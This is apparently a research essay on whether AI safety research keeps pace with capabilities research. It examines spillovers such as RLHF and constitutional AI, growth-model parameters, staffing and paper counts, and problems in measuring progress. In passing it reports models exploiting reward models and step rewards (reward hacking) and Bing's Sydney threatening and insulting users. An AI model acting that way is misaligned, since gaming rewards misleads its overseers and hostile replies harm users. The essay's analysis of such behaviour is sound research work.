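How much of the effect came from RLHF depends on how well a chatbot would have done without it, and the two comparisons in the thread are poor tests of that. One is between two similar OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only the later was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference was modest. But commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the models might also have had different training data, and that the earlier one had already benefited from human feedback because it had imitated answers that human reviewers rated highly.

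The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. The critic guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behaviour would suggest that the alternatives weren't good enough to sell. Sydney is still a useful reminder that chatbots that differ little on ordinary requests can differ a lot when users try to make them misbehave.

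It is also unclear how soon someone else would have developed RLHF for chatbots, though the research from before 2017 makes it likely that somebody would have done so eventually. The critic said that no lab focused on capabilities had done so except OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic hardly counted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. One of Sparrow's lead researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind, so Sparrow isn't good evidence of independent discovery either.

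### AI feedback

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, trains a model in two stages, using a list of written principles. In the first, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers, then learns from the rewritten versions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model. Anthropic aimed to make models harmless without having people label large numbers of harmful answers, and to learn how AI could help people supervise AI.

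The clearest sign that capabilities researchers adopted constitutional AI comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of Anthropic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published two years later, describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for tasks where no program can check the answer. The model voted on answers and was trained on the votes. DeepSeek credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations and expects such feedback to help models improve themselves. This is much better evidence of influence than a citation, because a competitor names the method, explains its purpose and reports a benefit.

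*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model in which AI feedback had a smaller role. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of answers four times each and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, all from requests that needed no special reasoning. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The reasoning model's ability in mathematics and programming came mainly from rewards for answers that a program could check. AI feedback therefore made the model more pleasant to use but probably did little for its reasoning.

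Even without Constitutional AI, companies would probably soon have replaced human judges with AI ones. The savings were obvious, and capabilities researchers also wanted a cheap way to compare chatbots. DeepSeek took the format for its comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges the answers of others.

Credit for later methods is even harder to assign. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes RM-R1, a 2025 reward model that writes out its own criteria and reasoning before scoring an answer, which improves its results on reasoning-heavy tasks. Constitutional AI also uses written criteria to judge answers, but teachers mark essays that way too, so the resemblance alone doesn't show where the idea came from.

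### Step-by-step supervision

Training a model on final answers alone can reward faulty reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out. Some safety researchers therefore wanted to reward each step of a model's reasoning, which is known as process supervision. They hoped that models would then reason in ways people could follow and approve of, instead of reaching good results by unacceptable means.

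DeepMind researchers compared the two kinds of supervision on primary-school mathematics in 2022 and found that they led to similar numbers of wrong answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. For each test problem, the model produced up to 1,860 solutions, and a reward model picked the one it rated highest.

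| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on individual steps | 78.2% |

This comparison wasn't quite fair because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of supervision differed, and process supervision still did clearly better. They called this a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualification "at least in the math domain". Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that this kind of feedback improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute about eightfold would.

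This project may not have been safety research. In his talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that his team worked on making language models better at hard reasoning problems, and he turned to alignment only near the end. Judged by its main purpose, the project was capabilities research that used an idea safety researchers also had reasons to like. Safety researchers did contribute something, since one of its ten authors was Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time. But crediting them with the whole gain would exaggerate how much safety research advanced capabilities.

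Four of the people who worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step* are among the 21 "foundational contributors" OpenAI names for o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024. This overlap makes it likely that the project's lessons reached o1, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1 on step-by-step labels. When Hunter Lightman, one of the four, and his colleague Noam Brown discussed o1's origins with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Brown said that the model had taken years of research, much of which hadn't worked out.

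DeepSeek's experience is clearer, and it counts against process supervision. Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct final answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so a company could build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and given up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the reasons behind research decisions, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Models also learned to exploit the step rewards.

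Other capabilities researchers kept the detailed feedback of step-level rewards but stopped having people judge the steps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of follow-up research, describes a method called PRIME that works out scores for individual steps using only labels for final answers. This saves the cost of human labelling but removes much of the original safety benefit, because no person has approved the steps.

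RLHF may have contributed more to reasoning models than process supervision did. DeepSeek trained its models with GRPO, a less compute-intensive variant of the algorithm used for InstructGPT. Like RLHF, it discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. By the time companies wanted to train models to reason, RLHF had already given them experience, software and working examples of reinforcement learning on large language models.

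### Interpretability and the design of new models

In 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. The researchers argued that these parts account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. Their long-term aim was to understand models well enough to make them safe.

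Within a year, designers of new kinds of language model were citing this work. Most language models use attention, which compares every word with every other word and so needs a great deal of computation for long texts. The team behind H3, a design published in December 2022 that needs less computation, tested existing alternatives to attention on a small artificial task based on induction heads and a similar one that involved recalling pairs of items. The alternatives did badly, so the team built H3 to include the operations that seemed to be missing. The designers of Hyena, published two months later, used related tests to guide their work.

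The cited idea helped researchers find and fix a fault, but they might have managed without it. Researchers outside safety had used a similar recall task since at least 2016, and anyone comparing a new design with attention would have wanted to know why it did worse. Neither H3 nor Hyena became the standard design for leading models, so the effect on capabilities was small. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists interpretability among the topics that could serve both fields, but it gives open questions rather than examples of companies adopting the results.

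Safety research can also influence capabilities work without being cited. DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had itself seen models exploit them. Safety researchers had been warning about reward hacking since at least 2016, and their warnings may have helped DeepSeek's engineers recognise the problem. Counting citations would miss such influence and include many references that changed nothing. Records of why researchers chose one design over another, including their failed attempts, would be more useful than citation counts.

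The best recent example of interpretability advancing capabilities is Goodfire's use of it in training to reduce hallucinations, though making fewer false statements is also a safety gain.

### Safety work without a visible return flow

These cases are all well known because they seemed to help capabilities, so they make safety research look more useful to capabilities researchers than it usually is. RLHF was supposed to prepare for more ambitious methods, such as debate and breaking hard questions into easier ones, but companies were selling products based on RLHF before those methods had become practical. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had expected them to start working with models much smaller than the largest GPT-3. He had been wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size.

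More recent safety work often has little effect on capabilities or reduces them. The synthetic text in *Alignment Pretraining* barely changed general ability, and Pathmanathan and Huang's defence against attacks lowered it. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also collected 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them only to train a safety reward. Tests for hidden behaviour, such as AuditBench, have no obvious use in making a model more capable.

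A random sample of safety papers would give a fairer picture than a list of successes, but it could miss the most important cases. If one safety paper in 500 has a large effect on capabilities, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Researchers would need to combine the sample with a search for the few large successes. They would also need help from AI companies, because a safety technique could be improving the companies' best models without anyone outside knowing. The companies publish much less about how they train these models than OpenAI did in 2022.

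### How strong the loop looks

Knowledge has passed from capabilities research to safety research and back at least once. Capabilities researchers developed reinforcement learning algorithms, which safety researchers used for RLHF. RLHF then helped make reinforcement learning a normal part of training language models, which made reasoning models easier to build. Safety researchers later used reasoning models for deliberative alignment. Researchers in each field probably progressed faster because of the other, though they might have found another way without it.

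The estimates from the ChatGPT dispute give a rough idea of the loop's strength. The table treats each estimate as a speed-up of capabilities research spread over 2017 to 2022. It also assumes that safety knowledge doubled in that time, which nobody has measured.

| Estimate | Speed-up over five years | Implied φ_C |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano on his own work (taken as 0.3%) | 0.3% | 0.004 |
| Christiano on ChatGPT's release, upper end (4 weeks) | 1.5% | 0.02 |
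| The critic on ChatGPT's release, upper end (16 weeks) | 6% | 0.09 |

If safety knowledge quadrupled instead, each value of φ_C would be half as large. The two estimates for ChatGPT overstate the knowledge spillover from RLHF because they include the effects of investment and publicity, but they also leave out every other safety technique. RLHF probably had the largest spillover of any of them, so a φ_C far above 0.1 would be surprising for those years.

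A return flow of this size hardly changes the pace ratio. In the earlier example with an inflow of 0.5, a φ_C of 0.09 lowers the ratio from 0.70 to 0.69. Each trip around the loop returns only about 4.5% of the original gain, and growth in that example would become explosive only with a φ_C above 2. The return flow is therefore probably too weak to drive long-run growth in both fields. But φ_C could be higher now. As AI systems do more of the research, methods that make them follow a researcher's intentions more reliably could speed up capabilities work much more than they did in 2022.

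These numbers remain guesses because a speed-up depends on when someone else would have found the same technique. Suppose a safety technique makes capabilities research 5% faster. Capabilities end up about five weeks ahead if the technique arrives two years earlier than it otherwise would have, but less than five days ahead if it arrives three months earlier. Two people who agree on how useful the technique is could therefore still disagree eightfold about its effect.

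The same uncertainty applies to the benefits. One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference for good or ill. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is true for both safety and capabilities. Anyone who dismisses the harm to safety because RLHF was inevitable should also give it less credit for making models safer.

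It is even harder to say what the researchers would have done instead. Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train large language models in general. He thought RLHF itself mattered less. If so, capabilities research mainly gained skilled people, which φ_C doesn't measure. Some of those people might have joined capabilities teams anyway. He also expected faster progress later to cancel much of any delay, because companies would discover that their models could do more than they had realised.

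A company could partly answer the question by retraining a recent model without a technique that came from safety research and measuring how much worse the model became. It should give its engineers the same time and computing power to find a replacement, because simply removing the technique would exaggerate its importance. Even then, the engineers would know that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like, so they would probably find a substitute sooner than researchers who had never heard of it.

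## Whether research fields meet the theory's conditions

The growth models depend on more than the direction of spillovers between fields. In Bondarev and Krysiak's model, spillovers rise in proportion to knowledge, researchers move to wherever spillovers make them most productive, and knowledge from each field can be used in every other. Research in general doesn't meet the first condition, safety research probably doesn't meet the second either, and the third holds only in part. Whether safety research keeps pace therefore depends less on whether knowledge flows in a loop than on how fast each field's research input grows, which nobody has measured well for safety.

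### Diminishing returns in chips, software and the whole economy

A field that met the full-proportion condition by itself would have a β of zero. All three estimates of β that Davidson and colleagues use are above zero.

| | β | Research input needed to keep the same growth rate after knowledge doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much |
| Software | About 1 | Twice as much |
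| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |

The figure for the whole economy comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chips have the lowest β, even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, because transistor density grew much faster than research effort. The 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings. If density doubled every two years over the same fifty years, it doubled about 25 times, so each doubling of density went with only about a sixth of a doubling in research effort.

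Software matters most for AI, and its β is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of how many times software's efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If we measure knowledge by efficiency, β is 1 divided by that number.

| Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Implied β | Range for β |
|---|---|---|---|
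| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3–2.5 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 1.07 | 0.9 | 0.4–2.2 |

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, growth becomes explosive when β is below 1 and fades when it is above 1. Tadepalli's own condition is stricter because it also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. Both parts of the condition held in 49% of simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability.

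Tadepalli estimates β at about 0.9 by dividing the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies by the growth rate of AI models' efficiency. Staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, judging mainly by how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score on a science test fell. Both figures are uncertain, because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten and the staff figure includes people who do no research. If the number of researchers grew only half as fast as total staff, β would be about 0.5. Counting the computing power that researchers use for experiments as another input would raise β again.

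Treating capability knowledge as a single stock also causes a problem. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and finds that neither can make up for a lack of the other.

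Similarly, a cheaper model gives safety researchers more help with tasks AI can already do, but no help with judgements it can't make. Safety research could therefore have a high φ_S while models are learning new tasks and a much lower φ_S while they are only getting cheaper.

There seems to be no published estimate of β for safety research. Producing one would require an index of safety knowledge and a record of research input over the same years, and the field has neither. Using the software estimate for safety research would be risky. *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2008) builds a growth model with many industries and finds that their productivity grows at different rates mainly because they differ in how far new knowledge builds on old. The paper calls this receptivity, and in the simplest case it equals 1 − β. If research input grows by 3% a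 year in two industries, productivity grows by 6% a year in one with a receptivity of 0.5 and by 3% in one with a receptivity of zero.

With a one-way spillover, the long-run pace ratio is inversely proportional to β_S, so assuming that β_S is 0.5 when it is really 1 gives a ratio twice the true value.

With every estimate of β above zero, steady growth in AI knowledge most likely depends on rising research input, whichever way the spillovers run.

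### How companies and donors decide on safety research

In Bondarev and Krysiak's model, firms bid for researchers, and those in the fields that receive the most useful spillovers can bid highest. This describes ordinary industry fairly well. Ngai and Samaniego report that earlier studies found no robust link between demand for an industry's products and how much it spends on research relative to sales. How productive the research is and how much of the benefit the firm keeps explain research spending better. When they matched their model to American data, the correlation between predicted and actual research spending was close to 80%.

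Safety research has no such market. Much of it depends on how much AI companies choose to spend on it, and much of the rest depends on universities and donors. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of roughly 2,300 safety papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, while the next most often acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in 10.

A donor gives money because a problem looks dangerous or neglected. If better AI models made safety researchers twice as productive, a donor might fund more of them because each grant would achieve more, or fewer because the same work would need fewer people. In Bondarev and Krysiak's model, higher productivity always attracts more researchers, so their result that a field receiving spillovers keeps a steady share of researchers may not hold for safety research. Safety's share could stay steady only if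 companies and donors decided to keep it steady.

### Rough values of r_S and r_C

If spillovers don't determine how many people work on safety, that number has to be measured directly. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) describes investment in safety roles as tiny compared with spending on making systems more powerful. Olson's rough count was about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

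The 3.4% figure is a poor guide to how research effort is divided, because most employees of AI companies aren't researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. If research were 10% of existing staff at Olson's four companies, 373 safety researchers would be about a third of all the researchers. The true share is probably lower, because open roles reflect planned hiring rather than current staff, and some safety staff don't do research.

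Publications don't settle whether the fields meet the theory's conditions either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the safety share of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. It warns that adding a paper to an index, as DeepMind does, isn't equivalent to putting a post on the front page of a company's website. Even after allowing generously for chance, the differences between the companies are hard to establish.

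For the pace ratio, the field's growth matters more than its size. The number of people doing technical safety work full-time at dedicated organisations has risen by 21% a year since 2010, according to a 2025 count. This probably understates the growth, because the count assumes that each organisation has been its 2025 size since it was founded. An organisation that grew from one person to ten is counted as ten in every year. The number for 2022 in an earlier count was about half the 2025 figure, which would mean growth of 26% a year, though the later count covers more organisations.

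Capabilities research has grown much faster by the same kind of measure. Tadepalli estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown by about 136% a year since late 2022. Computing power has grown faster still, with Anthropic's spending on it rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. There seems to be no comparable figure for spending on safety. If a company gave safety research a constant share of its computing power, safety's computing power would grow as fast as the company's total, and the gap in growth between safety and capabilities research would come only from staff numbers.

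Measured by conference papers, however, safety research has grown faster than other research. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the same three conferences rose from 9 to 744 a year, while all other papers rose from 2,692 to 11,505. Papers are a crude measure of input, and 9 is a very small base. But paper counts include work by academics who take up safety topics without joining a safety organisation, and there are now many such academics. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

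The table shows what each measure implies for a one-way spillover if both βs are 1. Its growth rates are in the continuous form that the equations use, so 136% a year becomes 86% and 21% becomes 19%. The inflow needed for matched growth is then 1 − r_S / r_C.

| Measure of research input | r_S | r_C | φ_S needed for matched growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and total company staff | 19% | 86% | 0.78 |
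| The same, if company researchers grew half as fast as total staff | 19% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Safety papers and total company staff | 74% | 86% | 0.14 |
| Safety papers and other papers | 74% | 24% | None |

The last row is the least believable, because the companies do much of the most important capabilities research and publish little of it. The first row errs in the other direction, because it leaves out most academics who work on safety and counts salespeople as capabilities researchers. The true requirement is probably between 0.14 and 0.78, a range too wide to settle the question.

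A lower β_C would raise the required inflow, because capability knowledge would grow faster for the same research input. With β_C at 0.5, the estimate for language models, the required inflow in the first row would be 0.89. Better counts of researchers would help more than a better estimate of φ_C in determining whether a one-way spillover is enough, unless the return flow is much stronger than the history of human feedback suggests.

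Companies have begun to supply some of the missing data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. If every leading company reported its allocation of computing power each year, with separate figures for safety and capabilities, outsiders could calculate r_S and r_C for computing power directly.

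### Secrecy and separate communities

The models also assume that every field can draw on all the knowledge in the fields linked to it. But Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see what is going on inside AI companies, and Denain and Hutcheson had to infer some of the companies' plans from job advertisements. For instance, they concluded from 15 open roles at OpenAI that it was developing a portable device with a camera.

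If secrecy only delays by a fixed time when outside safety researchers learn something, it doesn't change the long-run pace ratio, just as using two-year-old models doesn't. The ratio falls if companies publish a shrinking share of what they know. If public knowledge grows only 1.5-fold each time the companies' total knowledge doubles, an inflow of 0.5 from public knowledge is equivalent to an inflow of only 0.29 from total knowledge. In the earlier example, in which research input grew by 10% a year in capabilities and 2% in safety, this would lower the pace ratio from 0.70 to 0.49.

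That calculation is too pessimistic for some kinds of safety research. A researcher can use a company's newest model to write code or search transcripts without knowing how the company trained it. Secrecy harms research on how training produces dangerous behaviour far more, because such research depends on details that companies don't disclose.

The companies also share some knowledge through joint work. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety conference papers but led only about 42 of them. On the others, they worked with people elsewhere, who presumably learned things from them that aren't in any paper.

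Researchers may also miss published work because they belong to different communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with problems such as bias and accountability. About 83% of co-author links stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of co-author links within one community rose to about 91%.

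The division is less complete than it seems from the 83% figure. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords their papers matched, and about half of those with two or more papers matched keywords from both lists. Researchers can also read work by people they have never written with.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to capabilities research. Safety researchers have more reason to keep up with capabilities research than with ethics, since they work on the same models as capabilities researchers and often for the same companies. But the fragility does carry over. If a few people provide most of the links between two fields, φ_S and φ_C can fall when those people change jobs, even though both fields publish as much as before.

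### What patents show about other industries

Patents usually cite earlier patents, so economists can use the citations to trace knowledge from one industry to another. Ngai and Samaniego found weak spillovers between industries and strong ones within them. Most of the flow within an industry was between firms.

If AI research is similar, strong spillovers within capabilities research would confirm that the growth theorem gives no reason to require a return flow from safety research. But weak spillovers between fields would bring safety research little knowledge from capabilities work, so it would have to rely on its own staff and money to keep pace.

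There are two reasons to expect a larger inflow in AI. Capabilities and safety research are much closer than most industries are, since both study the same models with many of the same methods. Citations also miss knowledge built into the products a field uses. A drug company that buys faster computers benefits from chip research without citing any chip patents, and a safety researcher who uses an AI coding assistant may never cite the research behind it.

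### Theory and practice in England, 1600–1800

The closest thing to a direct test of a two-way spillover comes from economic history. Joel Mokyr argues that modern growth began when propositional knowledge (how nature works) and prescriptive knowledge (how to do things) started to improve each other. Earlier waves of invention had died away, but in the eighteenth century, according to Mokyr, better theory began to produce better technology, which in turn improved the theory.

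Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, gives waterwheels as an example. Theories of moving water were usually wrong at first, but they gave engineers something specific to test. Engineers such as John Smeaton experimented systematically with working models, and their measurements improved the theory. Traditional wheels were about 30% to 40% efficient, while the improved designs reached 60% to 80%.

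To find out whether such cases were typical, Koschnick used about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions. Titles of the time averaged 55 words and read like abstracts. Books from this period have no usable citation records, so Koschnick used a language model to compare the titles' meanings. The model was trained mostly on texts written before 1800, because a modern one might not treat a "fire engine" as a steam engine.

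Koschnick then calculated two scores for each title:

- Its innovativeness is high if it resembles the next 20 years of work in its own field more than it resembles the field's past.
- Its received spillover is high if it resembles the previous 20 years of the other kind of knowledge more than similar recent titles in its own field did.

Koschnick narrowed the collection to subjects such as physics, chemistry, navigation and scientific instruments, leaving 3,119 practical titles and 2,940 theoretical ones for the main tests. These tests measure whether titles that received more spillover were more innovative, allowing for subject, year and length. The numbers in the table are elasticities, so 0.146 means a title with 1% more spillover was about 0.146% more innovative.

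| Period | From theory to practice | From practice to theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | Negative | Neutral |
| 1720–1739 | Changing sign | Neutral |
| 1740–1759 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.146 | 0.114 |

By the last period, a practical title that received twice as much spillover from theory was 10.6% more innovative, and a theoretical title that received twice as much spillover from practical work was 8.3% more innovative. Patents alone showed a similar result for 1760–1779, but there was no significant effect for textiles, where inventors may have relied more on tinkering.

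To check whether these patterns came from changes in the way people wrote, Koschnick repeated the test with spillovers from fields that should have made no difference, such as poetry, drama and travel writing. None of them showed a similar rise, and neither did philosophy or law, which are closer in style to the theoretical and practical books. Across all 44 other subject classes, only the effect of medicine on theoretical work in 1740–1759 was stronger than the corresponding result for theory and practice in either of the last two periods, though Mokyr's definition of theoretical knowledge would include much of medicine. The results also held after a language model rewrote every title in the same plain style.

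The scores are noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, the correlation between innovativeness and later citations was only 0.02. Such noise would normally hide a relationship rather than create one, unless the same error raised both of a title's scores. The tests with unrelated fields make that less likely, since the error should have affected them too. Still, Koschnick describes the results as associations and doesn't claim that spillovers made any particular book more innovative.

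These data support Mokyr's account of a loop between theory and practice, but they can't show that growth needed one. Spillovers in both directions turned positive at almost the same time, so there was no long period with spillovers only from theory to practice that would show how much England could have grown without the loop.

The figures 0.146 and 0.114 also can't be used as values of φ, because Koschnick compares titles from the same year, which removes any gain shared by a whole field. If every safety researcher got a better model on the same day, this method would find no spillover, even if φ_S were large.

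The negative results from before 1720 may be the most useful for AI. The growth models usually treat φ as a positive constant, but here it changed sign. Early theory sometimes misled practical people. The belief that nature abhors a vacuum implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but suction pumps fail above about 10 metres. An immature theory of how models learn could mislead safety researchers in the same way, and that inflow would then slow them down.

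Koschnick also found that authors were more likely to draw on the other kind of knowledge, practical or theoretical, if they had been to university or belonged to the Royal Society or the Society of Arts. Practical writers gained more from theory when their work involved precise measurement, and theorists gained more from practice when they used Newtonian mechanics or the scientific method. This fits the evidence Li cites that companies must invest in their own training and facilities to use knowledge from elsewhere. For safety research, these findings are a reason to train people who understand both safety and capabilities and to develop better measurements.

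Researchers could apply Koschnick's method to AI papers. Koschnick checked the method's innovation scores on 545,505 modern article abstracts, using windows of five years instead of 20, and found that articles with a 1% higher score had about 2.6% more citations. For AI, researchers would test whether safety papers that draw more on recent capabilities work are more innovative than other safety papers, and whether capabilities papers that draw more on recent safety work are more innovative than other capabilities papers. They could use spillovers from unrelated topics at the same conferences as a comparison. The study would miss whatever companies keep secret, but it would measure both directions in the same way, which the case histories of RLHF and deliberative alignment can't do.

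## Whether safety has kept pace so far

Newer AI models do better than older ones on several measures of safety, so safety research has not stalled. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether it has kept pace with capabilities, because there is no common unit for measuring progress in the two fields. Even some people at the companies that build the models doubt that there is enough safety knowledge.

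### Scales without a natural zero

The pace ratio is meaningful only if percentage increases are meaningful on both scales. Squaring an index of safety knowledge, as in an earlier example, can make safety appear to be pulling ahead instead of falling behind. More generally, raising the safety index to the power a and the capability index to the power b multiplies the pace ratio by a/b, so some choice of a and b can produce any positive ratio.

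A worse problem with many indices is that their zero is arbitrary. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143, so 14 more points looks like 10% growth. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the order of the models and the gaps between them unchanged, but the same 14 points would then look like 33% growth. Epoch AI has also published results on an equally valid scale where the best models gain about 0.6 units a year.

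Test scores do have a zero, but they also have a maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The share of right answers rose by a factor of 2.8 while the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of 6.9, and either could be used to measure progress. Scores then stopped rising even though the models kept improving, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

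Working time is a better unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked these estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The estimated lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

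Even so, the growth rate depends on which tasks are in the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can do with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated length was 33 times that found at OpenAI and 41 times that found at Google. Between June and October 2026, the length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than extrapolations from the benchmark implied.

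### Two measures of capability that disagree

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies compare their progress by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

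The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI may just have been catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.05 a year between late 2022 and late 2026, roughly twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during this period, which may have distorted the comparison. He also notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

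Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has a more basic objection. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which produced much of the recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

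| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by as much as 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Kaplan also worries about using loss as a limit on AI development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

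These objections matter for the pace ratio because the acceleration appears at different times on the two measures. Progress on the ECI sped up in late 2024, when loss was barely moving. Loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching change in trend. For the same safety research, a pace ratio based on loss would therefore have looked high until the end of 2025 and then dropped sharply, while one based on the ECI would have dropped more than a year earlier.

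According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning. Improving that skill can raise test results without changing loss much. If so, capability has at least two components, which a single stock C can't represent.

The measured speed of progress also depends on which company is measured. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but a chart of the best model at each date can make it look as if the whole industry sped up twice.

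### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Measuring safety is harder still, because a more capable model may score better on a safety test for reasons unrelated to safety. *Safetywashing* was the first paper to test this systematically. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results. The paper then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

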